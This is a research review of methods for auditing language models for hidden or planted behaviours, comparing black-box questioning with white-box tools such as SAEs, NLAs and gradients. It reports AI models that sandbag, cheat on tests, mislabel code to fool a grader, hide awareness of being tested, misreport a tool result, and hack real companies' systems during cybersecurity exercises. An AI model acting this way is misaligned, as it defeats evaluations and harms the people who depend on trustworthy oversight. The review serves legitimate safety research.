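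A noisy tool can also distract an agent from a method that was working. One configuration gave agents results from Petri, an open-source program in which one model invents scenarios to draw bad behaviour out of another. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them spent their questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have. On the easiest models, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

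An agent may fail to form the right hypothesis even when it has the evidence. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are a strong hint in hindsight, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The same failure occurs with black-box evidence. For a model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, Petri's summaries described the pattern directly, and agents mistook it for sycophancy.

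A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools, so the rankings could change as models improve. They could also change with the background material the agent is given. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, varied this material for Petri's auditing model and measured how often it got other models to cheat on impossible coding tasks. When the auditor had records of the target's earlier behaviour, the average cheating score rose in all four auditor-target pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Most of the effect remained when they supplied only the abstract of a related benchmark and no records. If a paragraph of context can matter this much, small differences between tools in a single agent set-up deserve little weight.

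### Training a model to describe itself

Instead of reading activations, someone with access to a model's weights can train it to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each copy describe its behaviour when asked. The same adapter can then be attached to a new fine-tuned version of Llama whose behaviour nobody knows.

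On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads or steers activations. These results come from the models before the researchers fixed the KTO bug, so it is unclear whether the adapter would beat the 58.0% that the best black-box tool later achieved. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved the training method by averaging the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models to create extra examples. With this change, held-out AuditBench models stated their hidden behaviour 4.7 percentage points more often.

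The adapter is weaker at finding causes. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on the open-source replication of the model from the original game. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of its 52 reward-model biases, compared with 2 without it, but they never revealed that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models. The adapter also works less well on behaviours that the starting model already had. In two tests, models described such behaviours 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers had added the same behaviours afterwards.

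### Separating inside information from better questions

If an agent succeeds with an SAE and fails without it, the activations may have contained something that questioning could not have revealed, or the SAE may have suggested a question that a better interviewer would have asked anyway. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. It argues that AuditBench is open to the problem because its agents have no fixed limit on questions and its designers don't control how much the models explain about themselves. The regulation example fits this criticism, since black-box prompting found the same behaviour more often than the SAE did.

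Pando is a set of 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario the model sees ten facts about a car, such as its price, colour and horsepower, and decides whether to buy it. The rule might be to buy if the car is new and costs less than $30,000. Each rule uses one to four of the ten facts, so the researchers know exactly what a good tool should find. A third of the models learned to state their true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to confidently state a false rule based on entirely different facts.

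An agent sees ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and has to predict its decisions on 90 other cases. Call the ten examples D, the model's explanation V, the tool's output W, a new case X and the model's decision on that case Y. Write Acc* for the highest accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the information in brackets. Zhong and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

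The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much, on average, the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new case. The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can ignore the tool. For the right-hand inequality, the best strategy is to pick the more probable answer, so the gain in accuracy can't exceed the average amount by which the tool's output shifts the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality limits that average shift to the square root of half the information.

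If the tool supplies 0.02 nats of information, the gain in accuracy is at most √(0.01) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. (A nat is a unit of information, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries about 0.69 nats.) The actual gain can come very close to this limit. Suppose an investigator has no idea what the model will decide, and a tool gives a hint that is right 60% of the time. The hint carries about 0.0201 nats and raises accuracy from 50% to 60%.

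So a tool that only repeats what the model has already explained can't help a perfect reasoner. But real agents are imperfect reasoners, and such a tool might still help them notice patterns they had missed. An observed gain therefore doesn't prove that the tool found something unavailable from outside the model.

### What helped on Pando

This table gives the percentage of held-out decisions that agents predicted correctly, averaged over rules of all four sizes. Only the agent in the second row saw the models' explanations.

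| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked best. Gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 points when models gave no explanation or a false one. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change after a slight change to the numbers that encode each word of the input. Relevance patching refines this idea. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing, a method meant to map the chain of features leading to an output, gave no reliable benefit.

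Zhong and colleagues explain the difference by what the tools measure. For some of the car models, they calculated how much of the variation in each tool's importance scores came from a fact's involvement in the rule. Involvement in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation for relevance patching. For the logit lens it added only about 2%, while which fact it was (colour or brand, for example) accounted for 47%. The logit lens mostly picked up facts such as the car's colour whether or not the model used them, but an auditor needs to know what the model does with the information.

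The accuracy figures understate how well gradients found the relevant facts. On a combined measure of how many of the right facts an agent named and how many wrong ones it avoided, relevance patching beat the examples alone by 16.8 points when models gave no explanation. But an agent can know that price matters without knowing the cut-off, and for rules with four facts every method scored around 60%. The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to build a better tool. After 78 experiments, its best version improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

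A simple program with no access to the model's internals did about as well as the gradient methods. This baseline generated many possible decision rules, kept those that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1% with no explanation and 78.5% with misleading ones. The program knew what form the rules took, an advantage a real auditor wouldn't have. Still, its success means that the language-model agents had failed to use all the information in the examples, so part of the improvement from gradients may have been possible without them.

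Training damaged the models, which may also have put some tools at a disadvantage. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the Pando models they tested had lost some of their general ability to chat, and that their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. When the researchers retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on those that had recovered the most general ability. This doesn't vindicate the logit lens, but it shows that a poor score can reflect the test model as well as the tool. Pando's rules are also far simpler than anything an auditor would worry about, and its agents can't choose which cases to see. It cleanly tests whether a tool reveals which inputs drive a decision, but provides little evidence about open-ended investigation. Whether planted behaviours of any kind resemble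 ordinary ones is a separate question.

### When the fault is a missing ability

Black-box methods did much worse in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Sandbagging matters because governments and companies use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models for the game (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Some underperformed under certain conditions, and the others were harmless decoys with odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team had to identify the models that were sandbagging.

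In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly using transcripts, prompting and probes. Once it could also train the models, it got two right, still no better than guessing. Black-box methods had very little success. Probes were more promising, but the decoys' odd habits caused false positives, and the blue team lost confidence in the probes.

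The contrast with AuditBench makes sense because the investigators were looking for different things. An AuditBench model behaves strangely in the right conversation, so an agent that tries enough conversations will often see it. A model that deliberately underperforms gives wrong answers, and these look much the same as the mistakes of a model that can't do better. Investigators therefore need evidence beyond the answers to tell the two apart.

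Further training was the most useful method. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the same test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a jump in scores didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This may not matter much for measuring a model's capabilities, but it matters more for judging whether the model is deceptive. Fine-tuning is also hard to apply to open-ended tasks where nobody can write a perfect demonstration.

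Shenoy and colleagues later tried a version of their adapter on the two underperforming models. With it attached, 33.0% of the models' replies described some form of underperformance, against 15.8% for comparable AuditBench models without that fault. The difference is a real signal, but with a false-alarm rate of nearly one in six, any single such reply would be weak evidence.

The game involved one blue team and very few models, so its results can't be used to estimate any method's success rate reliably. Taylor and colleagues also trained the models directly to underperform. A model that underperformed strategically without such training might have to reason about when and how to do so, which could reveal the behaviour to anyone reading its chain of thought. Or it might adapt to the investigators' methods and be harder to catch. The game does show that black-box access can be insufficient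 even for a well-prepared team. The methods that did better, probes and further training, need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

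## Whether tests on planted behaviours predict performance on ordinary ones

Nearly all the results so far come from models with planted faults, which researchers usually add by training an existing model on thousands of examples about a single subject. An ordinary fault would more likely come from a huge mixture of data that nobody designed to produce it. Whether scores on planted faults predict performance on ordinary ones therefore depends partly on whether training on a single subject leaves traces in the activations that ordinary training doesn't.

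### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed with 33 model organisms that planting a behaviour can leave marks that are easy to read. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats.

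The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on the same 10,000 web texts, all unrelated to the planted behaviour. They subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first five tokens, halfway through the network, and averaged the differences. In a toy example with three activations, the original might give (0, 3, 1) on a football report and the fine-tuned model (1, 4, 1). On a weather forecast, they might give (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0). The difference is (1, 1, 0) both times. If that direction represents baking, fine-tuning has shifted the model's activations towards baking whatever the text is about.

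Researchers can translate the difference into words, or enlarge it and use it to steer the fine-tuned model. When steered this way, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about high-growth stocks.

An agent built on GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the organisms when it had these readings and could send the models five prompts. Without the readings, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. However, Minder and colleagues found few or no traces when they applied the same method to models that had gone through ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

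They suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by giving cake-related words a higher probability from the start. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the difference direction with the same part of the original model's activation. (In the toy example, this turns (1, 4, 1) back into (0, 3, 1).) All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text.

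This suggests that mixing in unrelated data is an easy remedy. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially, and with 40,000 added texts the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. But the models, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, and this may partly explain why the traces weakened.

### The same behaviour trained seven ways

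A fair comparison has to hold the strength of the behaviour constant. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with 61 models built from two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

Six of the seven training methods add the quirk to a finished model. They train it on example conversations, synthetic documents, or pairs of replies, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the pairs to make the preferred reply in each more likely. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. It repeats a stage of the model's original training with the quirk written into less than 2.5% of the data.

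The researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the models within each family showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirk using activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

The gap between the easiest and hardest models was sometimes very large. For two OLMo models with the submarine quirk, the logit lens at the last layer gave submarine-related words an average of 68.7% of the probability in the model trained only on example conversations and 3.4% in the integrated model. Yet the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often on military prompts, 80.5% of the time against 75.2%.

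Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 distilled models, each a student trained to imitate the replies of a teacher model with the quirk. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because a student that shares its teacher's base can pick up traits through seemingly unrelated data. The quirk was much harder to identify in distilled models, especially when the teacher had learned it through DPO. The table shows how often an investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk.

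| Models | Average success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from models trained with DPO | 5.6% |

One possible explanation is that the fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which leaves a signature that students don't inherit because they learn only from their teachers' ordinary-sounding replies. Distillation is an easy way to make hard test cases, but those cases aren't necessarily realistic. The integrated models are better evidence about ordinary faults, and they were usually among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. The logit lens was less consistent, and worked relatively well on the integrated Italian-food model.

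One can't simply discount scores from the easier training methods, because the ranking of methods changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The effect of mixing in unrelated data also varied. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find twice, easier twice, and made little difference four times. This conflicts with the earlier result on mixing, perhaps because here the researchers kept the strength of the quirk constant. Shuffling the training data barely changed the scores, at least for the cake quirk, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the differences.

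Most of the successes also relied on comparing the model with a clean original. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the most readable submarine model without this comparison, the share of submarine-related words fell from 68.7% to about 0.001%. An outside auditor often won't have earlier versions of a model to compare with. The developer may have them, but a fault that arose early in training may be in those versions too.

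These models had about a billion parameters and silly quirks, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to results on a frontier model. But if the training recipe can change a tool's score this much for the same behaviour, a high score on model organisms made with one recipe is weak evidence that the tool will find faults that arose in some other way.

### When training damages the model

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's research note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that some *AuditBench* models repeat their training documents without being asked. Given only the words "Imagine a world", one began to discuss PRISM-4, the fictional assistant from those documents. In versions built on Qwen 14B and trained on documents, 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 of these completions, 41%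 had no connection to the prompt.

One of *AuditBench*'s creators replied that its core results came from the Llama versions, and that the Qwen versions' reasoning probably broke down because they were trained without reasoning. Another commenter thought most of the evidence for damage was weak, since a model trained to be poetic can be expected to follow instructions less precisely, but agreed that the planted quirks were too conspicuous for a test of auditing. If the Llama versions leak too, black-box tools would also benefit, because an agent that asks for enough free text will eventually see the leaked material. So *AuditBench*'s finding that questioning a model works better than reading its activations might not carry over to ordinary models either.

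Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the *Lottery* models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76, so damage does not always make a planted behaviour easier to find.

They then built their own organisms from Llama 3.1 8B, with biases in medical reasoning that depended on a patient's gender, age or race, and had an agent audit 163 of them. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the race bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat ability. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the race bias, while steering towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias. These are correlations across models that differ in several ways, so they can't show that damage caused the differences. But they make it hard to predict which way a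 damaged organism will skew a test.

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, because it preserved more of the original model's abilities. They also suggest averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q) × W₀ + q × W₁

Here W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the fine-tuned one, and q sets how much of the fine-tuning to keep. In one model with the age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent, while the model's other behaviour moved back towards the original's. The researchers advise against routinely mixing in chat data, which made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. Their models trained without chat data had hardly any readable traces for the mixing to remove.

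### A misread function

Better model organisms would still have planted faults. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for odd behaviour in ordinary models. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and uses Claude Opus 4.6 to pick out unexpected replies. An agent then tries different edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

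In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. The function takes two inputs, named max and min, and computes

floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the product runs from 0 to just under 10, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma said the function returned 2 to 9.

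Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent changed only the names of the inputs, to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma was apparently relying on what the names suggest, such as that an input called "max" is a maximum, instead of following the arithmetic.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

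Nobody can look up the true cause of an unplanted behaviour, so Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is how well they help someone predict what the model would do with a different input. A language model acting as the predictor reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Renaming the inputs of randomNum changed the frequency by 83 points, so the predictor should give that edit a high probability.

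The researchers excluded borderline cases by using only edits that changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The edits with little effect are still plausible guesses, because the investigating agent chose to test them. Some predictors could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

None of the tools helped. The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

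| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

Opus also got no uplift on a second target model, Qwen3 8B. The researchers allowed more tool calls, showed more of the tools' output, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings, but none of this helped.

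The predictors did make some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's explanations showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of the chance that the reminder would help.

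In another case, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the name of a streaming channel that the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's explanations often mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. They checked this for NLAs, using 479 edits that changed the behaviour. The explanations the predictor had read stated the causal link for only three of them, or 0.6%. Reading the explanations for every token in the conversation would have raised this to just 1.2%. Vaguer clues were common, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already see in the conversation.

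With no link to rely on, predictors using the NLA became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. This cut their accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and raised it from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B on the same data to answer yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved substantially on behaviours held out from training and came close to Opus 4.8.

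The improvement also carried over to a different kind of test. Users asked for a verdict on a personal dispute and added their own opinion, and the model then had to say whether it would have answered differently without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3 8B always said yes. After training, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model improved less. It said yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer, up from none.

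This is encouraging, but the training probably taught each model general patterns in how the target responds to edits, rather than how to introspect. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3 8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. Training models to give open-ended explanations, which would be more useful in practice, had mixed results. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were often specific, confident and wrong.

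### Why a tool can help in an audit and fail here

The three tools failed, which counts against using them to explain individual replies, at least in these models. How much it counts against using them elsewhere depends on what the test left out.

Predictors could read activations but not change them. This restriction was reasonable, because steering the model or editing its prompt comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. But a real investigator could do both, and the best evidence for NLAs comes from steering. The test also left out gradients, the internal tools that helped most on Pando. Gradients show which inputs a decision depends on, which is much closer to what the predictors needed to know.

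The conversation alone was also a strong baseline. It contained the names max and min, so an NLA's mention of misleading parameter names would have given the predictor little new information. Nobody knows how much room for improvement there was, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them. The researchers also kept only behaviours that a clean edit could explain, though they acknowledge that interpretability matters most where no such edit exists, such as when deciding whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested affected its answer.

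A defender of NLAs could also object that they are meant for generating hypotheses, not for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this using the four case studies in the original NLA work. In one, a model had replied in Russian to an English prompt, and the NLA pointed to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the objection, although there were only four cases and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers.

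This is consistent with the success of NLAs in the auditing game, where the NLA's explanations mentioned reward-model biases that appeared nowhere in the conversation. A concept that seems so out of place is a good clue, and the agent mostly just had to name it. In the randomNum case, the cause was easy to see, but it was hard to tell whether it mattered.

So the two experiments differ both in where the behaviour came from and in what the investigator had to find out. An ordinary model might also have a hidden tendency that appears in its activations as an out-of-place concept. An NLA might well reveal it, though the *Lottery* results suggest that the signal could be much fainter than in a typical model organism. Giving predictors the same task on models with planted behaviours would help show which difference matters more. If the tools failed there too, the difficulty would come mostly from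 the kind of question. If they succeeded, there would be much more reason to distrust results from model organisms.

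## Looking inside Claude models before release and after incidents

Anthropic also uses white-box tools on the models it sells, sometimes before release and sometimes after a model has done something alarming. Nobody planted a known fault in these models, so the researchers have to check a tool's findings some other way.

### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language, and the cause wasn't clear from the outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over five such transcripts, each with a different response language, and counted how often its explanations mentioned each language. The explanations mentioned the response language well before the model began writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian transcript, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka",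 the most obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

The model seemed to persistently treat the user as someone whose first language wasn't English, so the researchers hypothesized that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint hints. They searched the fine-tuning data and found pairs like this.

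The search is a good check because its result doesn't depend on the NLA being right, but it shows only that a plausible cause existed. Showing that the pairs were responsible would require retraining the model without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report doing this, and they don't say what Anthropic did with the pairs. (Repairing them would be sensible even if the hypothesis were wrong.) It is also unclear how much the NLA was needed, since Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models could often guess this cause from a description of the behaviour.

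The second fault appeared in automated testing. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code-execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

A model that misreports what a tool returned might be deceiving the user, even if its answer is correct. The NLA explanations suggested instead that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then looked back at that answer rather than the tool's output. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone.

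They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the original problem, contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's output. Two quite different tools therefore give the same source for the 491. The graph doesn't establish whether the model meant to mislead. The conclusion that it didn't depends on the NLA not having mentioned deception earlier, which is weak evidence because NLA explanations leave a lot out.

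Fraser-Taliente and colleagues again report no fix. The diagnosis would be most useful for choosing a fix, because a model that relies too much on its own arithmetic needs different training from one that hides things from users.

In another case, the model kept writing 48 as the answer to a maths problem while its own calculations kept giving 24. Before using the NLA to investigate, the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers.

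### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic looks for most faults with behavioural tests, which work only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will misbehave in 5% × 10% = 0.5% of them. A developer who runs 200 tests will see about one failure, while the rate in real use could be 20 times as high. If the next version recognises 99% of tests but is otherwise the same, the measured rate will fall to 0.1% and the model will appear to have improved.

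In 2025, Anthropic tried to get around this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that often remarked that it was probably being tested. Researchers identified internal representations associated with this recognition, suppressed them while the model ran, and watched for worse behaviour. In some tests the model did misbehave more often, which suggests that recognising tests had been improving its results. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes Anthropic using the same approach on a later model. (A system card is the long document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.)

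This kind of experiment is more informative than measuring awareness alone because it also tests whether the awareness affects behaviour. But the result can be hard to interpret, because a direction that represents "this is a test" may overlap with one that represents "something here is suspicious", and a less suspicious model might behave worse for that reason alone.

### Measuring awareness the model doesn't mention

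In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test. But the NLA's explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

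To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, ran the NLA on them, and had a language model judge whether each explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 explanations did. Two of the researchers judged 186 explanations by hand and found 97% agreement with the language model.

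By this measure, awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. In transcripts from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the method flagged 2 out of 50. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the researchers treated 4% as roughly the level of noise. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so an evaluation that scores just over 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary coding.

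No one can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers made three kinds of changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and tested whether the NLA measure moved in the expected direction.

They first compared evaluations with real use, as above. They then steered the model using the difference between its activations on a prompt that described a test and on a similar prompt that didn't. In all six evaluations they tried, adding this difference raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the changes were small enough to be noise.

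Given these results, the NLA probably picks up something related to test awareness. The steering result is the least surprising of the three, because the researchers added a representation of testing to the same activations they then read with the NLA. The rewriting result may instead reflect the loss of the exam format, which the rewriting also removed. A model can recognise that a question looks like one from a benchmark without forming any view about why it is seeing the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it difficult to design a grader that separated references to a test from descriptions of a task's format.

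The percentages also depend heavily on the rule that one explanation out of 50 is enough. If each explanation has a probability q of being flagged, and the flags are independent, the probability of flagging the transcript is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

This is about 5% for q = 0.1% and about 39% for q = 1%. Doubling the number of tokens would nearly double the 5% figure without any change in the model. A score of 20% therefore doesn't mean the model thought it was in a test 20% of the time. The researchers recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions.

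The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail evaluation, it was lower than the rate at which the model said it suspected a test. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from replies of several thousand, so they often missed the relevant sentence. But the NLA explanations showed no awareness even for tokens right next to such a sentence, so sparse sampling does not fully explain the gap.

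A far simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that NLAs are preferable because the question could lead the model to connect clues it hadn't connected while working, and because a deceptive model might lie. These arguments are reasonable, but the researchers didn't compare the two methods, so it is unknown how much better an NLA works here.

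### Unspoken reasoning about graders

A model may also recognise during training that it is being graded, without saying so. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a training transcript in which the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its answer called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the NLA's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead one.

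A careful reader of the code could have caught the macro and the false label. The NLA added a claim about motive, which matters because a model trying to fool its grader may do so on other tasks, while one that merely mislabelled its code may not. Anthropic also used SAEs on this model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the system card's white-box methods, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels are guesses, as with any SAE, but the researchers used gradients to find which features had a causal effect.

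A toy experiment on Opus 4.6 gives better evidence about motive. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's explanations mentioned both the reward and a suspicion that this was a test.

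Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then edited the explanations, changing "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. Applying this vector at a single token of the prompt made the model much more likely to give an odd number, and worked better than a random vector. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it probably changed something the model used to decide its answer, rather than just making certain words more likely.

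By the time of Claude Mythos 5, in mid-2026, unspoken reasoning about graders was common in some parts of training. According to a summary of the system card by Digital Applied (2026), white-box tools detected hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating. In about 6% of episodes, the model was trying to exploit the grader. The awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, rather than the code itself. Anthropic also reported in the card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it knew these actions were transgressive.

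### What internals added after the cybersecurity incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises built by a contractor. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than misalignment, since the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation.

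In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have relied only on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and used credentials it obtained that way to enter a security company's database.

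Anthropic used both white-box and black-box methods to investigate whether Mythos 5 really believed its surroundings were simulated, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence. The black-box work included resampling, in which researchers edit a transcript, restart the model from that point, and see whether it acts differently. The white-box work used NLAs and the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word.

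| Method | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Showing each tool output to a fresh copy of the model | The copies read 79% of outputs as signs of a real system; in the original transcript the model did so 1% of the time |
| Resampling with added evidence that the target was real | At one key step, statements that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time |
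| Asking about possible harm in a "private" note | Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% |
| T-lens on sentences calling the environment simulated | Words of doubt were elevated at 11.6% of tokens, against 8.2% in a matched control |
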